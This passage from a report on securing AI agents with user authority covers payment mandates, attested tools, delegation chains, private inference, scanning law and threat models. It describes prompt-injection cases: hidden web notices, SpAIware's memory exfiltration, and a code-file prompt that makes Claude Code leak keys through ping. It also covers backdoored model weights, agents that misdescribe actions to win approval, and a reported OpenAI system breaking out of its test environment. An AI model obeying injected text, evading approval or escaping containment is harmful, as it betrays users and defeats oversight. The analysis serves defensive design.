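| The agent writes "Dinner with Mike, who is looking for another job" in the comments field | The purchase goes through |

The wrong date gets through because the agent turned "Thursday" into "this week" when it drafted the mandate, and the user did not notice. If the mandate had named Thursday in a field that the railway's software could read, the railway would have refused the Friday ticket. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit, but they must define a data format and an exact checking procedure for each. A seller who is unsure what the user wants can also ask them to return and confirm, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

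The comment is a harder problem. AP2 does not dictate what an order contains, so the railway has no reason to reject the comment. A limit requiring an empty comments field would come too late, because the railway would check it only after receiving the comment. The hash covers the whole order, so the signatures apply to the comment as well as the ticket. Only a check on the user's side, such as the flow rules that GAAP enforces, could have stopped the comment from being sent.

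AP2 does protect some other details. The agent must show each company only the limits it needs, so the railway doesn't have to learn about the 80-euro maximum, which might tempt it to charge 79. The payment mandate contains a hash of the order instead of the order itself. Only a few trains run each day, so someone could otherwise hash every likely order and look for a match. AP2 prevents this by requiring the railway to use a type of signature with a random component, which makes the hash unpredictable.

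Two other rules are weaker than they look. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the seller has rejected the first attempt, but it relies on the agent to comply, even though it does not trust the agent. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) requires the companies checking mandates to enforce such limits themselves. A "user-signed" mandate also need not be signed with the user's own key. AP2 accepts a signature from the agent's provider if the company checking it has that provider on a trusted list. The railway then has only the provider's claim that the user approved, which is poor evidence if the user and the provider later disagree.

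### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder containing its usage statistics and the billing records. A customer told the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, and it overwrote the records. The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy", which gave the problem its name.

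An agent with a mandate can make the same mistake. Suppose the owner of a timetable site earns commission on ticket sales and hides a false notice in its pages that the 45-euro trains have sold out. The agent relies on the notice and buys a ticket for 79 euros. The owner doesn't need anyone's key to do this, all the signatures are genuine, and the price is within the limit.

Aviv and colleagues point out that AP2 protects a transaction only after signing, so it does not cover the product listings, tool results and messages from other agents that shape the order beforehand. They list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight of them as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to attack, so they built a test system and carried out all eight there. They also cite an earlier test in which malicious content changed how an AP2-style agent ranked products and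 made it leak user data, despite the signed mandates.

The mandate still limits the damage. The timetable site can cost the user at most 34 euros, whereas if the agent held a general "buy tickets" token, an attacker who misled it could make it buy any number of tickets. Hardy similarly proposed that the customer give the compiler permission for a particular file along with the request, so that the compiler never has to use its own wider authority. This helps with agents too, but an agent can still mistake a stranger's text for part of the user's request.

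### What attested tools and signed messages prove

Three research systems authenticate more of the path between the user and the final action.

| System | What a successful check proves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | A genuine Omega platform ran the stated agent, model and policy on this input and produced this result | 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent and about 0.2 for the input and output |
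| AttestMCP | An authority certified the tool server's capabilities, and the message came from that server unaltered | 8.3 milliseconds per message at first, 2.4 once the certificate is cached |
| BlockA2A | The holder of a registered key signed the message, and nobody has altered the record since | Under a second for most critical operations |

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs agents and their model on enclave hardware. A policy engine outside the agent checks every tool call and every message to another agent, and each check takes about 40 milliseconds. In one test, the agent read an injected instruction to buy guitars in pairs. The policy allowed one purchase, so the engine blocked the second. The success rate of five kinds of attack fell from about 98 per cent to zero, although Omega stopped altered money transfers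 by asking the user.

Omega can reuse the attestation results that take longest to produce, so users do not wait 25 seconds for every action. Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to verify the attestation protocol, assuming that the hardware's own reports are sound. But the prototype they tested lacked the design's verified start-up and its hardware barrier between agents and the rest of the platform. They estimated that the barrier would add very little delay.

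The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, object that an MCP tool server declares its own capabilities and the agent's software cannot verify them. In their extension, AttestMCP, a platform company issues a certificate (the "attestation") listing what the server may do. Forough and colleagues classify AttestMCP as enclave-based, but it does not use enclaves.

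In 847 attack scenarios with models from 2024, AttestMCP cut the attack success rate from 52.8 to 12.4 per cent. That result assumes users carefully review every request to move data from one tool server to another. Most of the remaining attacks came through text that an approved server had legitimately retrieved, and certificates cannot prevent these attacks. AttestMCP also authenticates messages with a key that both sides share instead of a digital signature, so neither side can later prove to an outsider which of them wrote a message.

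*BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for agents that hand tasks to one another. A2A agents describe themselves in an "agent card", and *A2ABreak* (2026) notes that signing the card is optional. BlockA2A gives each agent a public identifier tied to a signing key. It stores hashes of important events on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, and uses programs on the blockchain to revoke permissions. *AIP* (2026) objects that such an identifier shows who controls a key but gives no reason to trust that person. *InterSAGE* (2026), a later system from the BlockA2A project, drops the blockchain so that it can run on more kinds of device, including ones without an internet connection.

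### Three agents and one instruction

Now suppose the user's AI assistant passes the job to an AI travel agent, which passes it to an AI booking agent. All three run approved code in enclaves and sign all their messages.

| Sender | Message |
|---|---|
| User | "A ticket for Thursday's dinner, at most 80 euros. Don't tell anyone why I'm going." |
| Assistant | "A ticket this week, at most 80 euros, for a dinner with Mike." |
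| Travel agent | "The cheapest ticket this week. Purpose: dinner with Mike." |
| Booking agent | An order for Friday at 39 euros, with "dinner with Mike" in the comments field |

The railway could verify every enclave and signature in this chain and find nothing wrong. An enclave's measurement identifies the program but not its input, so it is the same whether the input is "Thursday" or "this week". A signature shows that the assistant wrote its message, but not that the message is faithful to the one before it. Omega's reports also cover each agent's input and result, so an investigator could later find where "Thursday" was dropped. But someone would have to compare the meanings of two sentences, because a hash can't.

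Forough and colleagues contrast AI agents with ordinary online services, which can pass each other tokens listing exact permissions. Agents pass on the user's intention only in natural language, which each agent can misread or rewrite. The researchers know of no standard mechanism for proving that the final action stayed within what the user authorised.

Even the proofs about code do not combine automatically. If the assistant has checked the travel agent's enclave and the travel agent has checked the booking agent's, no current enclave design lets the user conclude from those checks that the booking agent is trustworthy. A2A is also designed to hide agents' reasoning and memory from one another, so the booking agent cannot look up the user's original request.

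### Sending the limits along with the task

One way to narrow the gap is to pass on the user's limits as signed data, separate from the prose, and let each agent tighten them but never loosen them. If P stands for the set of purchases each party may make, then

P(booking agent) ⊆ P(travel agent) ⊆ P(assistant) ⊆ P(user)

The assistant could change "Thursday, at most 80 euros" to "Thursday, at most 60 euros", but not to "this week". The railway could check the whole chain without understanding the agents' conversation.

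Protocols do not yet offer verifiable delegation as standard. *AIP* proposes a form that works across both MCP and A2A. AP2 could in principle let one shopping agent pass a mandate to another, but version 0.2 leaves this out. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) finds that none of A2A's four official example extensions deals with governance.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) argues for attaching permissions to a task instead of an agent. Standing authority may allow an agent to pursue a legitimate goal by illegitimate means. A2A 1.0 provides part of what task-based permissions require. An agent can stop mid-task and ask for authorisation, and the request travels back along the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. But the specification deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to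 revoke it. A "yes" to one ticket could therefore become a lasting permission in one company's software and expire at once in another's.

Machine-checkable statements of intent, such as AP2's open mandates, are further along. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, are now developing AP2. They are also drawing on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework, according to the unofficial site agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026).

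These statements suit wishes that fit into fields, such as a date, a price or a seller, but not "somewhere Mike would enjoy". In AP2, the shopping agent also has to translate the user's words into fields. AP2's documentation requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of the request before the user approves, so the user has to read it closely to catch a misreading of "this week".

Tighter limits also mean more interruptions. If Thursday's trains sell out overnight, an agent restricted to Thursday has to wake the user or fail to buy a ticket. Either outcome is reasonable for a purchase, since a Friday ticket is useless for a Thursday dinner, but users who have to approve every small change may start asking for looser mandates.

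## Does encryption protect the user from the agent's maker or from a government?

The company that makes an agent trains its model and writes its standing instructions (the system prompt), and users normally see neither the training nor the instructions. An agent could therefore serve someone else's interests even if it read its user's chats inside a flawless enclave and bought only what a signed mandate allowed.

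A central part of Matthew Green's case against relying on private inference is that encryption doesn't protect the user from the agent's maker or from a government. He thinks Apple's enclaves probably keep the operator from reading requests, but the user has to worry about other parties too. A helpful assistant, an advertising tool and a police informer can run on the same hardware with the same encryption, and differ only in their prompts and perhaps a little extra training. No cryptographic primitive, such as a cipher or a signature scheme, rules out the prompts that produce the last two. Green concludes that any protection has to come from law, politics and companies' incentives.

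### Informing on the user and favouring an advertiser

Green is right about the cryptography. Private inference cannot stop an agent from reporting to its maker, for the same reason that it cannot stop a hostile web page. If the maker instructs the agent to send it a report, a perfectly trusted party running the same agent would send that report too, so the security proof still holds. Unlike a stranger who plants text in a web page, the maker does not have to trick the model, because it can write the instruction itself.

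Green's commercial example is advertising. An agent can read years of private conversations on people's phones that technology companies cannot, and to be useful it has to work out what its user wants. A company that runs the search engine and also writes the agent's prompt can decide how much detail goes into each query. Green describes what companies could do and what they would gain from it, but gives no example of a company that has done it.

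GAAP's flow rules would block a secret report to the maker, but the user would need to get GAAP from someone other than the maker. Flow rules also don't prevent favouritism. If two restaurants suit all six dinner guests and the agent follows a prompt to prefer the one that pays a commission, the rules would allow the booking because it contains the same facts as an honest one and goes to a recipient the user has approved.

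### What outsiders can check

The best reply to Green is that users do not have to take the maker's word for what the software does. Apple keeps a public log and publishes its binaries, so if it added software that reports on users, any researcher could look for it. Apple also promises researchers access to live servers at Google in a special research mode.

How well this works depends on where the maker has put the unwanted behaviour.

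| Where the behaviour comes from | What an outsider can find |
|---|---|
| Ordinary program code | A connection to an advertiser or a stored copy of requests, given enough time with the binary |
| A system prompt inside the measured software | The wording of the instruction |
| A prompt that the server loads after the measurement | That the program accepts such prompts, but not what they contain |
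| The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts | Which weights are running, but not how the model will behave |

The first two rows address Green's concern. Researchers would easily notice a prompt telling the agent to report tax fraud, and a company that expects them to read its prompts has a good reason not to write one like that. The third row resembles the configuration-file flaw that Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system.

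A model's weights are harder to check. If a company fine-tunes its model to favour one restaurant chain before measuring the software, the fingerprint will match the altered weights, the log will list that fingerprint, and every phone's check will succeed. Attestation can reveal changes made to the weights after the measurement, but it can't detect this earlier change because it has no unaltered version for comparison. Inspecting the weights doesn't help much either, since nobody can reliably predict a large model's behaviour from billions of numbers.

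Researchers can test the model's behaviour instead. If a model should choose equally often between two equally good restaurants but picks the one from a sponsor's chain 55 per cent of the time, about 800 trials would usually be enough to show the bias. But researchers would first have to suspect that the model favoured that chain. A model that misbehaves only after reading a certain phrase is much harder to catch, because there are far too many phrases to try. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁴ six-word sequences.

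### Questions a government could put to an agent

Green also worries about who can question an agent that knows everything about its user. Police might want to ask it whether someone has illegal images or is cheating on their taxes. They could describe this as protecting privacy, because officers would not look through anyone's files and would hear only about likely offenders. It makes little difference whether the model runs on the phone or in an enclave, because only the answer has to leave there.

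The agents would also make mistakes. Suppose a government puts one question to the agents of 100 million people, of whom 10,000 are guilty. If the agents catch 90 per cent of the guilty and wrongly report 0.1 per cent of everyone else, they report 9,000 offenders and about 100,000 innocent people.

Schneier (2026) argues that the need for human labour has always limited mass spying, and that AI removes this limit because it can sort millions of conversations by topic and summarise them. An agent that keeps notes on its user has already done part of this sorting and summarising.

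In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by a company acting on its own. Green points out that a company could therefore have its agents look for crimes and pass the serious ones to the police. He compares this to Apple's 2021 plan to check users' photos for child sexual abuse material, which Apple gave up, as the software developer Michael Tsai noted on his blog in December 2022. Apple had to design a system just for that purpose, whereas a general-purpose agent might need only a new line in its prompt.

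### Britain's notice to Apple

In the United Kingdom, the government can serve a company with a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to give the authorities access to data. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed on 19 November 2026 that Apple had received one. The government had refused to confirm or deny this for almost two years.

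The notice concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices. Apple cannot read this data, even when it receives a lawful request. It withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025. The government later narrowed its demand to UK users, and Apple returned to the tribunal to challenge it (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and will hold a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) also lists the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty among the claimants.

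The government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that online data should be no different. It says it never gets direct access to a company's systems. It also says the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability that Apple has used to help the police for years.

A similar order could apply to an agent's stored memory. If the user alone held the keys, the company would have to give itself access or withdraw the feature, as Apple did. For the agent's cloud processing, a government could try to make Apple approve a version of the software that keeps a copy of each request, since Apple alone approves the software that its devices trust. Apple would have to list the new version in the public log even if the order was secret, so researchers might find the change. But the log couldn't stop Apple from obeying, and an order to retrain the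 model would leave much less for researchers to find.

Christakis and Swire note that such demands would differ from those about messaging. A government that wants access to encrypted messages asks a company to expose conversations between other people, whereas with a chatbot it asks the company to remain able to read what people tell the company's own product. They add that police already have location records, device metadata and ordinary cloud backups, so they would still have other sources of information if they lost access to one kind of conversation.

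Pressure also comes from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. Green reads its published rules as requiring encrypted messengers to detect and report crimes, which is roughly what he fears agents will do. He also notes that British scanning proposals have covered terrorism, fraud and hate speech as well as child abuse. An agent that understands ordinary conversation could look for all of these, so a regulator would not have to wait for companies to build a detector for each.

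### The EU's scanning talks

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that critics call Chat Control. The original draft covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which apps would have checked through client-side scanning, on the user's own device before encryption or after decryption. Rudl (2026) recounts in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament rejected this, as did the member states' governments after years of negotiation. The governments' November 2025 negotiating position no longer obliged companies to scan all private messages, but critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) said it would still pressure them to do so voluntarily.

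In 2026 the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out, but they disagreed about the rest. As of June, according to Meister (2026) in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, the governments wanted to let companies scan all users voluntarily, while Parliament wanted to require them to scan suspects. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) adds that at least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover known abuse images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. Parliament would accept only searches for known material, aimed at specific users and approved in advance.

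Before EU governments voted on a new mandate in early December, nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The talks then ended without agreement (Lekander, 2026, *EU’s Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse*). A temporary regulation from July 2026 therefore stays in force until 3 April 2028. It lets companies scan messages voluntarily but expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted ones.

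This exclusion covers Mike's message as it travels between the two phones. It is less clear whether it would cover a copy that an agent sends to an ordinary server, because the negotiators were concerned with messaging services, not assistants that read the messages afterwards.

The dispute over new images and grooming also matters for agents, because an agent that already reads everything would have most of the abilities needed to detect both. Software can find known images by comparing them with a list, but it has to interpret the content to recognise a new image or a grooming conversation. Green observes that messaging companies have resisted building systems that do this for private messages. With such agents in place, a future government could argue that scanning encrypted chats no longer requires companies to build anything new.

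### Who notices misuse if nobody can read the chats?

The opposite concern is that private AI protects people who use it to do harm. AI companies ordinarily run automated classifiers over conversations, send suspicious ones to human reviewers and refer the most serious to the police. Christakis and Swire point out that the company needs the plaintext for all of these steps. They expect the police to cite recent investigations of violent threats in which chatbot conversations became evidence. In one of these, the Tumbler Ridge case of February 2026, OpenAI controversially did not refer the conversations to the police, and it could not have done so if the service had been private, because it would not have had the plaintext.

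Companies can also improve a safeguard by reading the conversations in which someone got around it. Christakis and Swire expect this work to become slower and less precise when companies can't see how people use their models.

Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, thinks the monitoring is the greater danger. In an interview published in November 2026, he called it "a machinery of mass surveillance" larger and more efficient than any before it. He says the current method is to score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst to human reviewers (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). He also says people confide in a chatbot because it feels like a friend, when they are really in a group chat with a great many strangers.

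Marlinspike would rather have AI companies watch their models. The companies would train narrow models, each able to recognise one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check their general models. His interviewer, Tyler Cowen, mentioned a recent case in which an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face, and asked whether using AI to watch AI really counts as watching. Marlinspike said it does.

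That case suits his proposal because the model misbehaved. The proposal is less convincing when a person misuses a model that is working normally. A company can test in advance whether its model refuses to help with a burglary, but it is much harder to test for a burglar who asks one agent when a neighbour is away, another how a lock works and a third for the price of a van. Each request is harmless, and only someone who can see all three might notice the plan. Monitoring every user could reveal it, but would also mean watching millions of people who are planning no crime.

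### Confer

Marlinspike also runs a private chat service called Confer. He says only users can read their Confer conversations, and that Claude and ChatGPT are not private, although the big companies could build a private service. Freedom of the Press Foundation explains that Confer encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device creates and stores, and that people with the right expertise can check which code is running. Goodin (2026) reports in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* that the whole service, including its language model, runs entirely on open-source software.

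This makes Confer easier to inspect than Apple's system, whose source code is only partly public. A service that uses a publicly available model can also prove that it has not altered the weights, because anyone can compare their fingerprint with the original's. That protects users from changes by the service, but not from anything the model's developer trained into it. Even when all the code is open, researchers have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

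### Moderation inside the enclave

A company can also check for misuse without reading conversations by running the checks inside the enclave. Christakis and Swire describe how Meta does this for its private chats. The model is trained to refuse some requests, such as how to build a bomb. Separate classifiers, including Llama Guard 2, also check the prompts and answers and can trigger a refusal. The enclave encrypts the refusal before sending it to the user, so Meta sees neither the request nor the classifier's result. For suicide and self-harm, the model generally directs people to expert help instead of refusing. Users who repeatedly try to get around the safeguards are temporarily blocked.

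Meta can still review a conversation if the user reports it, but people using the model to commit a crime are unlikely to do that. The classifiers also miss what they would miss in an ordinary chatbot, such as a harmful request disguised as fiction or spread over many messages. An enclave that deletes everything after a conversation cannot connect it with the same person's next one, so a lasting ban would need a record outside the enclave, linked to the user's account.

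This design changes who can be held responsible. People who sue AI companies over suicides or violence usually argue that the company knew, or should have known, about the danger. Careful monitoring can therefore give plaintiffs evidence against a company, and a company that cannot read its chats faces less legal risk. Christakis and Swire suggest that courts and regulators would have to examine how the company designed its classifiers and refusals, because they would have no individual conversations to review.

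If the enclave reported dangerous users as well as refusing them, as some will want, it would create the channel that Green worries about. This would be true even if it sent out only a name and a category, such as "planned violence", and kept the conversation secret. A company or government could later add tax fraud to the list of categories. Researchers could see from the published code that the channel exists, but they would find it much harder to establish what triggers a report, because that depends on the classifier's weights.

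## What should a threat model for an agent with user authority include?

Enclaves, flow rules and signed mandates each protect the user from some parties but not others. To identify the parties they don't protect against, a designer needs a threat model, which is a statement of what needs protection, from which adversaries and under which assumptions. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for writers of internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) explain that a threat model is used to identify the threats that matter and to rule others explicitly out of scope.

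The internet threat model in RFC 3552 assumes that the attacker controls almost the whole network but that the computers at either end are not compromised. It describes protecting a conversation once one of those computers is compromised as "extraordinarily difficult". End-to-end encryption makes the same assumption. An agent makes that assumption harder to rely on, because it works at one end of the conversation and may act on anything it reads there. *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model* (Arkko and Farrell, 2021) proposes extending the model to include endpoints that are compromised, are malicious or have interests that differ from the user's.

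### Whom do the published threat models trust?

Forough and colleagues list four classes of adversary. An external attacker can write text that the agent reads and can observe the agent from outside. A co-tenant is another customer running a program on the same machine. A malicious infrastructure operator controls the cloud's hardware and management software. A compromised agent takes part in the user's task and can lie to the other agents.

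The survey also sets nine security goals. The inputs, the model and the agent's memory should stay confidential. The intended code should run, and nobody should be able to alter the agent's tool calls. The system should establish who sent each message, where each result came from and whether it is recent, and it should resist side channels. None of the nine goals covers whether a recipient ought to have the data, because the survey is about what hardware can protect.

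Forough and colleagues rank the four classes by increasing strength, but the ranking is a poor guide to how much danger each class poses to the user. Enclaves mainly protect against the operator and do nothing to stop an external attacker from misleading the model. The external attacker can also try this by sending an email, which is much easier than taking over a data centre.

Stanley and colleagues, who built GAAP, and Shim and colleagues, who built FlowSeal, made different choices.

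| Party | Forough and colleagues | Stanley and colleagues | Shim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers whose text the agent reads | Adversary | Adversary | Left out |
| Someone asking the agent for information | No separate class | No separate class | Adversary |
| The model | Assumed to be the intended one | Adversary | Trusted, but easily fooled |
| Whoever runs the model | Adversary | Adversary | Trusted |
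| Tools and outside services | Possible adversary | Adversary | Trusted |

Because of these differences, a designer cannot assume that a combined system would keep all the guarantees. FlowSeal depends on a language model to check what the agent is about to disclose, but Stanley and colleagues assume that an attacker may control everything a model writes. Under that assumption, FlowSeal's checker would guarantee very little.

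Shim and colleagues leave out prompt injection partly because newer models resist it better. They cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures as a production model from four months earlier. Leaving it out is a reasonable way to isolate the leaks they study, but an assistant that reads its user's mail needs protection against the remaining failures.

Researchers disagree about whether to trust the model itself. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists hostile users, documents, tools, agents and insiders as threats, but assumes that the model is sound. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that security must hold whether a bad action results from an attack, a mistake or the model's own misaligned aims. The second approach is safer for an agent with user authority, given how often prompt injections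 have succeeded.

A threat model also depends on whose interests it serves. In *AgenTEE* (2026), users trust their own phones, but the companies that supply the model, the agent and the apps want to keep their model weights and code secret, and they trust neither the phones' ordinary software nor one another. *I-HITL* (2026) is designed for an online service that wants to know whether a person was responsible for a message. The computer running the agent may be fully compromised, and the person may be dishonest, for example by blaming the agent for their own actions.

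### Are agents really different from ordinary cloud services?

Forough and colleagues argue that agents need their own threat model because four properties set them apart from microservices, the small programs that each do one job within a larger online service. Most of these properties have older counterparts.

One threat is that the data an agent reads can change what the agent does next. In a microservice, the developer's code decides what happens to a document. Forough and colleagues see no meaningful counterpart to this threat in microservices, but other software has had a similar problem for decades. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it.

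In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against relying on the comparison between the two attacks. Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from the text users enter. Language models lack this separation, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Another property is that an agent's authority is partly expressed in ordinary language. Forough and colleagues somewhat overstate the role of language, since a mail service still checks the agent's credential. The credential limits what the agent can do, and the user's instructions tell it which of those things the user wants. Human assistants have always had to interpret instructions this way, but software has not, so this property has the best claim to being new. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic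 AI*, find that for sixty years access control assumed that trusted code determined in advance which requests a program would make. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a similar point about Android, where developers can list the permissions an app needs because it does a fixed set of tasks. Nobody can write that list for an agent before its user has given it a task.

Agents also accumulate data over long periods, as mail archives and advertising profiles do. Forough and colleagues give the example of LeftoverLocals, in which a familiar kind of mistake, failing to clear shared memory, let one customer reconstruct another's conversation from data left in a graphics processor. A more unusual danger is that an agent's stored data can influence its later actions. In an attack called SpAIware, text from a document or website planted an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, which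 then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker, even if the user had closed the document.

The remaining property is that nobody can yet prove that a chain of agents has kept to the user's intention, as in the Friday train ticket example. Wei and Xiong note that researchers showed in 2011 how permissions could be misused when passed from one Android app to another, although those apps did not reword the permissions, whereas agents do reword instructions as they pass them on.

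Qi and colleagues also conclude that agents mostly extend and amplify the risks of chatbots. A designer can therefore reuse much of an older threat model, but must add the agent's own decisions to the list of things an attacker can influence.

### Assets, assumptions and time limits

A threat model for an agent with user authority should start with the data the agent can read. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong et al., 2026) includes private email threads and the attendee lists of calendar events, which can be sensitive even if the event's title is not. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds outgoing channels such as email, irreversible actions, and the record of what the agent did. The threat model should cover actions as well as data because an attacker who can make an agent spend money or delete files can do harm without reading anything.

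A threat model should have a separate entry for other people's data. Shim and colleagues distinguish the person the data is about from the agent that holds it. If the threat model covered only "the user's data", revealing Mike's job search would count as authorised as soon as the user clicked "allow", even though Mike was never asked and could not withdraw the permission.

The threat model should also connect each assumption to the guarantees that depend on it, as Wei and Xiong do for their own design. For the user's assistant, the main assumptions are:

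- The ciphers and signatures are secure, and nobody has stolen the keys. Otherwise, an attacker could read messages or forge approvals.
- The user's phone is sound. Otherwise, an attacker could read the chats directly and bypass any rules enforced there.
- The enclave's hardware and software work as designed. Otherwise, the cloud operator could read requests, but rules enforced on the phone could still limit what the agent sends to others.
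- The flow rules have correct labels and descriptions of each tool. Otherwise, data could leave through a tool that someone described wrongly.
- The user sees and reads what they are approving. Otherwise, approval adds little protection.

*Bounded Agents* normally assumes that only one party is compromised at a time. This is too optimistic for a personal assistant, because one company can have several roles. Meta, for example, both runs the data centre for its private assistant and approves the software.

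The threat model should state how long each piece of data and each permission lasts. A fact may stay in the context window for one task, but a note can last until someone deletes it. An AP2 mandate has an expiry time, whereas GAAP keeps a saved permission until the user revokes it. Suppose a user lets the agent share their calendar with a colleague in March, and the colleague joins a competitor in June. The saved permission would still let the agent share the calendar, even though the user's reason for granting it no longer applies.

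The threat model in *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) includes attackers who exploit expired permissions and outdated preferences. They may also plant a false statement that the agent's background summaries turn into a lasting "fact" about the user. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) makes it a goal to revoke a compromised agent's authority promptly. Revocation can prevent further disclosures but cannot recall what the agent has already sent.

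### One table of adversaries

The table combines the published threat models with the adversaries Matthew Green discusses, namely the agent's maker, strangers and governments. The last row covers unintended harm.

| Adversary | What it controls | Which guarantee still holds | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network observer | A view of the traffic's size, timing and destination | Encryption hides the content | Padding, and fewer visits to revealing sites |
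| Cloud operator | The machines that run the model and store its memory | Enclave isolation, and encryption of memory if only the user has the key | Guarded hardware and outside inspection of the software |
| Another customer on the same machine | Its own programs, which share hardware with the user's task | Enclaves block direct access to memory | Separate caches, and clearing memory after use |
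| Stranger | Emails, web pages and files the agent reads | Encryption protects what the agent does not send | Flow rules, and fewer ways to send data out |
| Person asking for information | Their own messages and shared documents | Signatures can identify them | Flow rules, and consent from the person the data is about |
| Service operator | What it receives from the agent, and its replies | Encryption in transit excludes outsiders, and mandates limit purchases | Flow rules, and requests with no unnecessary details |
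| Peer agent | Its messages, results and choice of further agents | Signatures identify the sender | Signed limits that agents can only tighten |
| The agent's maker | Training, prompts and updates | Attestation identifies the software | Tests of behaviour, independent flow rules and law |
| The state | Legal orders to any of these companies | Encryption still works if only the user has the key | Public software logs, courts and legislation |
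| Nobody (the agent makes a mistake) | Not applicable | Mandates still limit purchases | Flow rules, confirmations and ways to undo actions |

Some designers would leave out the last row. *AgentKernel* (2026) treats a poor decision that complies with the policy as a reliability problem, not a security problem. This distinction helps decide who should fix a fault, but if the agent emails details of Mike's job search to his manager, the user is harmed however the fault is classified. Stanley and colleagues include such mistakes in their threat model because GAAP checks a disclosure the same way whether an attacker or an error caused it.

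### The same assistant with more authority

An assistant might have access to its user's mail, calendar and encrypted chats, run its harness on the user's phone, and send difficult requests to a model in a cloud enclave.

Suppose the agent can only read, and shows its answers only to the user. Green, in *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents*, compares this to a human assistant in a windowless room with no internet or outgoing phone line. The network observer, the cloud operator, other customers on the machine, the maker and the state all matter because the agent sends text to the cloud. The agent sends no bookings to service operators and no tasks to peer agents, and only the user can ask it for information. A stranger can still distort a summary, and the agent's own mistakes can cause the user to miss an appointment.

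At this stage, a stranger should not be able to collect any data, provided the assistant has no other way to send it. SpAIware got data out by making the app load an invisible image whose web address contained the user's text. In another attack, a prompt hidden in a code file made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read secret keys and put them in a "ping" command. Claude Code ran the command without asking for approval because ping normally just tests a connection, but looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker. A read-only assistant must therefore be unable to load outside images or contact addresses that the model chooses.

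If the assistant can send messages with the user's approval, the rows for strangers, people asking for information and service operators change. A stranger's email can now lead to a disclosure, and a contact can ask the assistant for someone else's private details. Mail providers and restaurants receive whatever the user approves. The risks from the network observer and the cloud operator stay much the same.

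The user's approval becomes an important safeguard, so an attacker will try to get around it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) assumes a completely hostile agent, which may describe an action misleadingly, change the recipient after the user approves, split a disclosure into several messages or flood the user with requests. The approval screen should show the actual recipient and text instead of the agent's description, and the software must send exactly what the user approved. The design relies on the user's device being trustworthy, which is harder to ensure if the agent runs on it.

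User approval alone isn't enough, because even an accurate approval screen depends on the user's attention. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant proposes 20 messages a day, one in 200 discloses something it should not, and the user catches nine out of ten of these. The user would still approve three or four harmful messages a year.

If the assistant can act alone, the user no longer sees each message before it goes out. A stranger's text can then cause harm overnight, and a simple mistake can lead to a completed booking or a deleted file. The peer-agent row also matters if the assistant can pass on tasks. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents allowed one purchase each can together make two, so the agents need a shared limit. The cloud operator becomes more dangerous if the assistant has to work while the phone is off, because the assistant's credentials must be available in the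 cloud, and anyone who breaks into the enclave could act as the user.

Rules fixed in advance have to replace the missing approval. Wei and Xiong suggest limiting the effects an agent may have instead of the tools it may use, because permission to send email leaves open who receives it and what it contains. Software outside the model would check every tool call against the effects the user has allowed. The guarantee depends on the relation

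actual effects ⊆ declared effects ⊆ allowed effects

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also included on the right. Suppose the user allows the assistant to send a summary to Alice, but a document tells it to copy in Bob. The software blocks the message because its declared effects include a disclosure to Bob. If the user has allowed both recipients, however, the document can influence which of them gets the summary.

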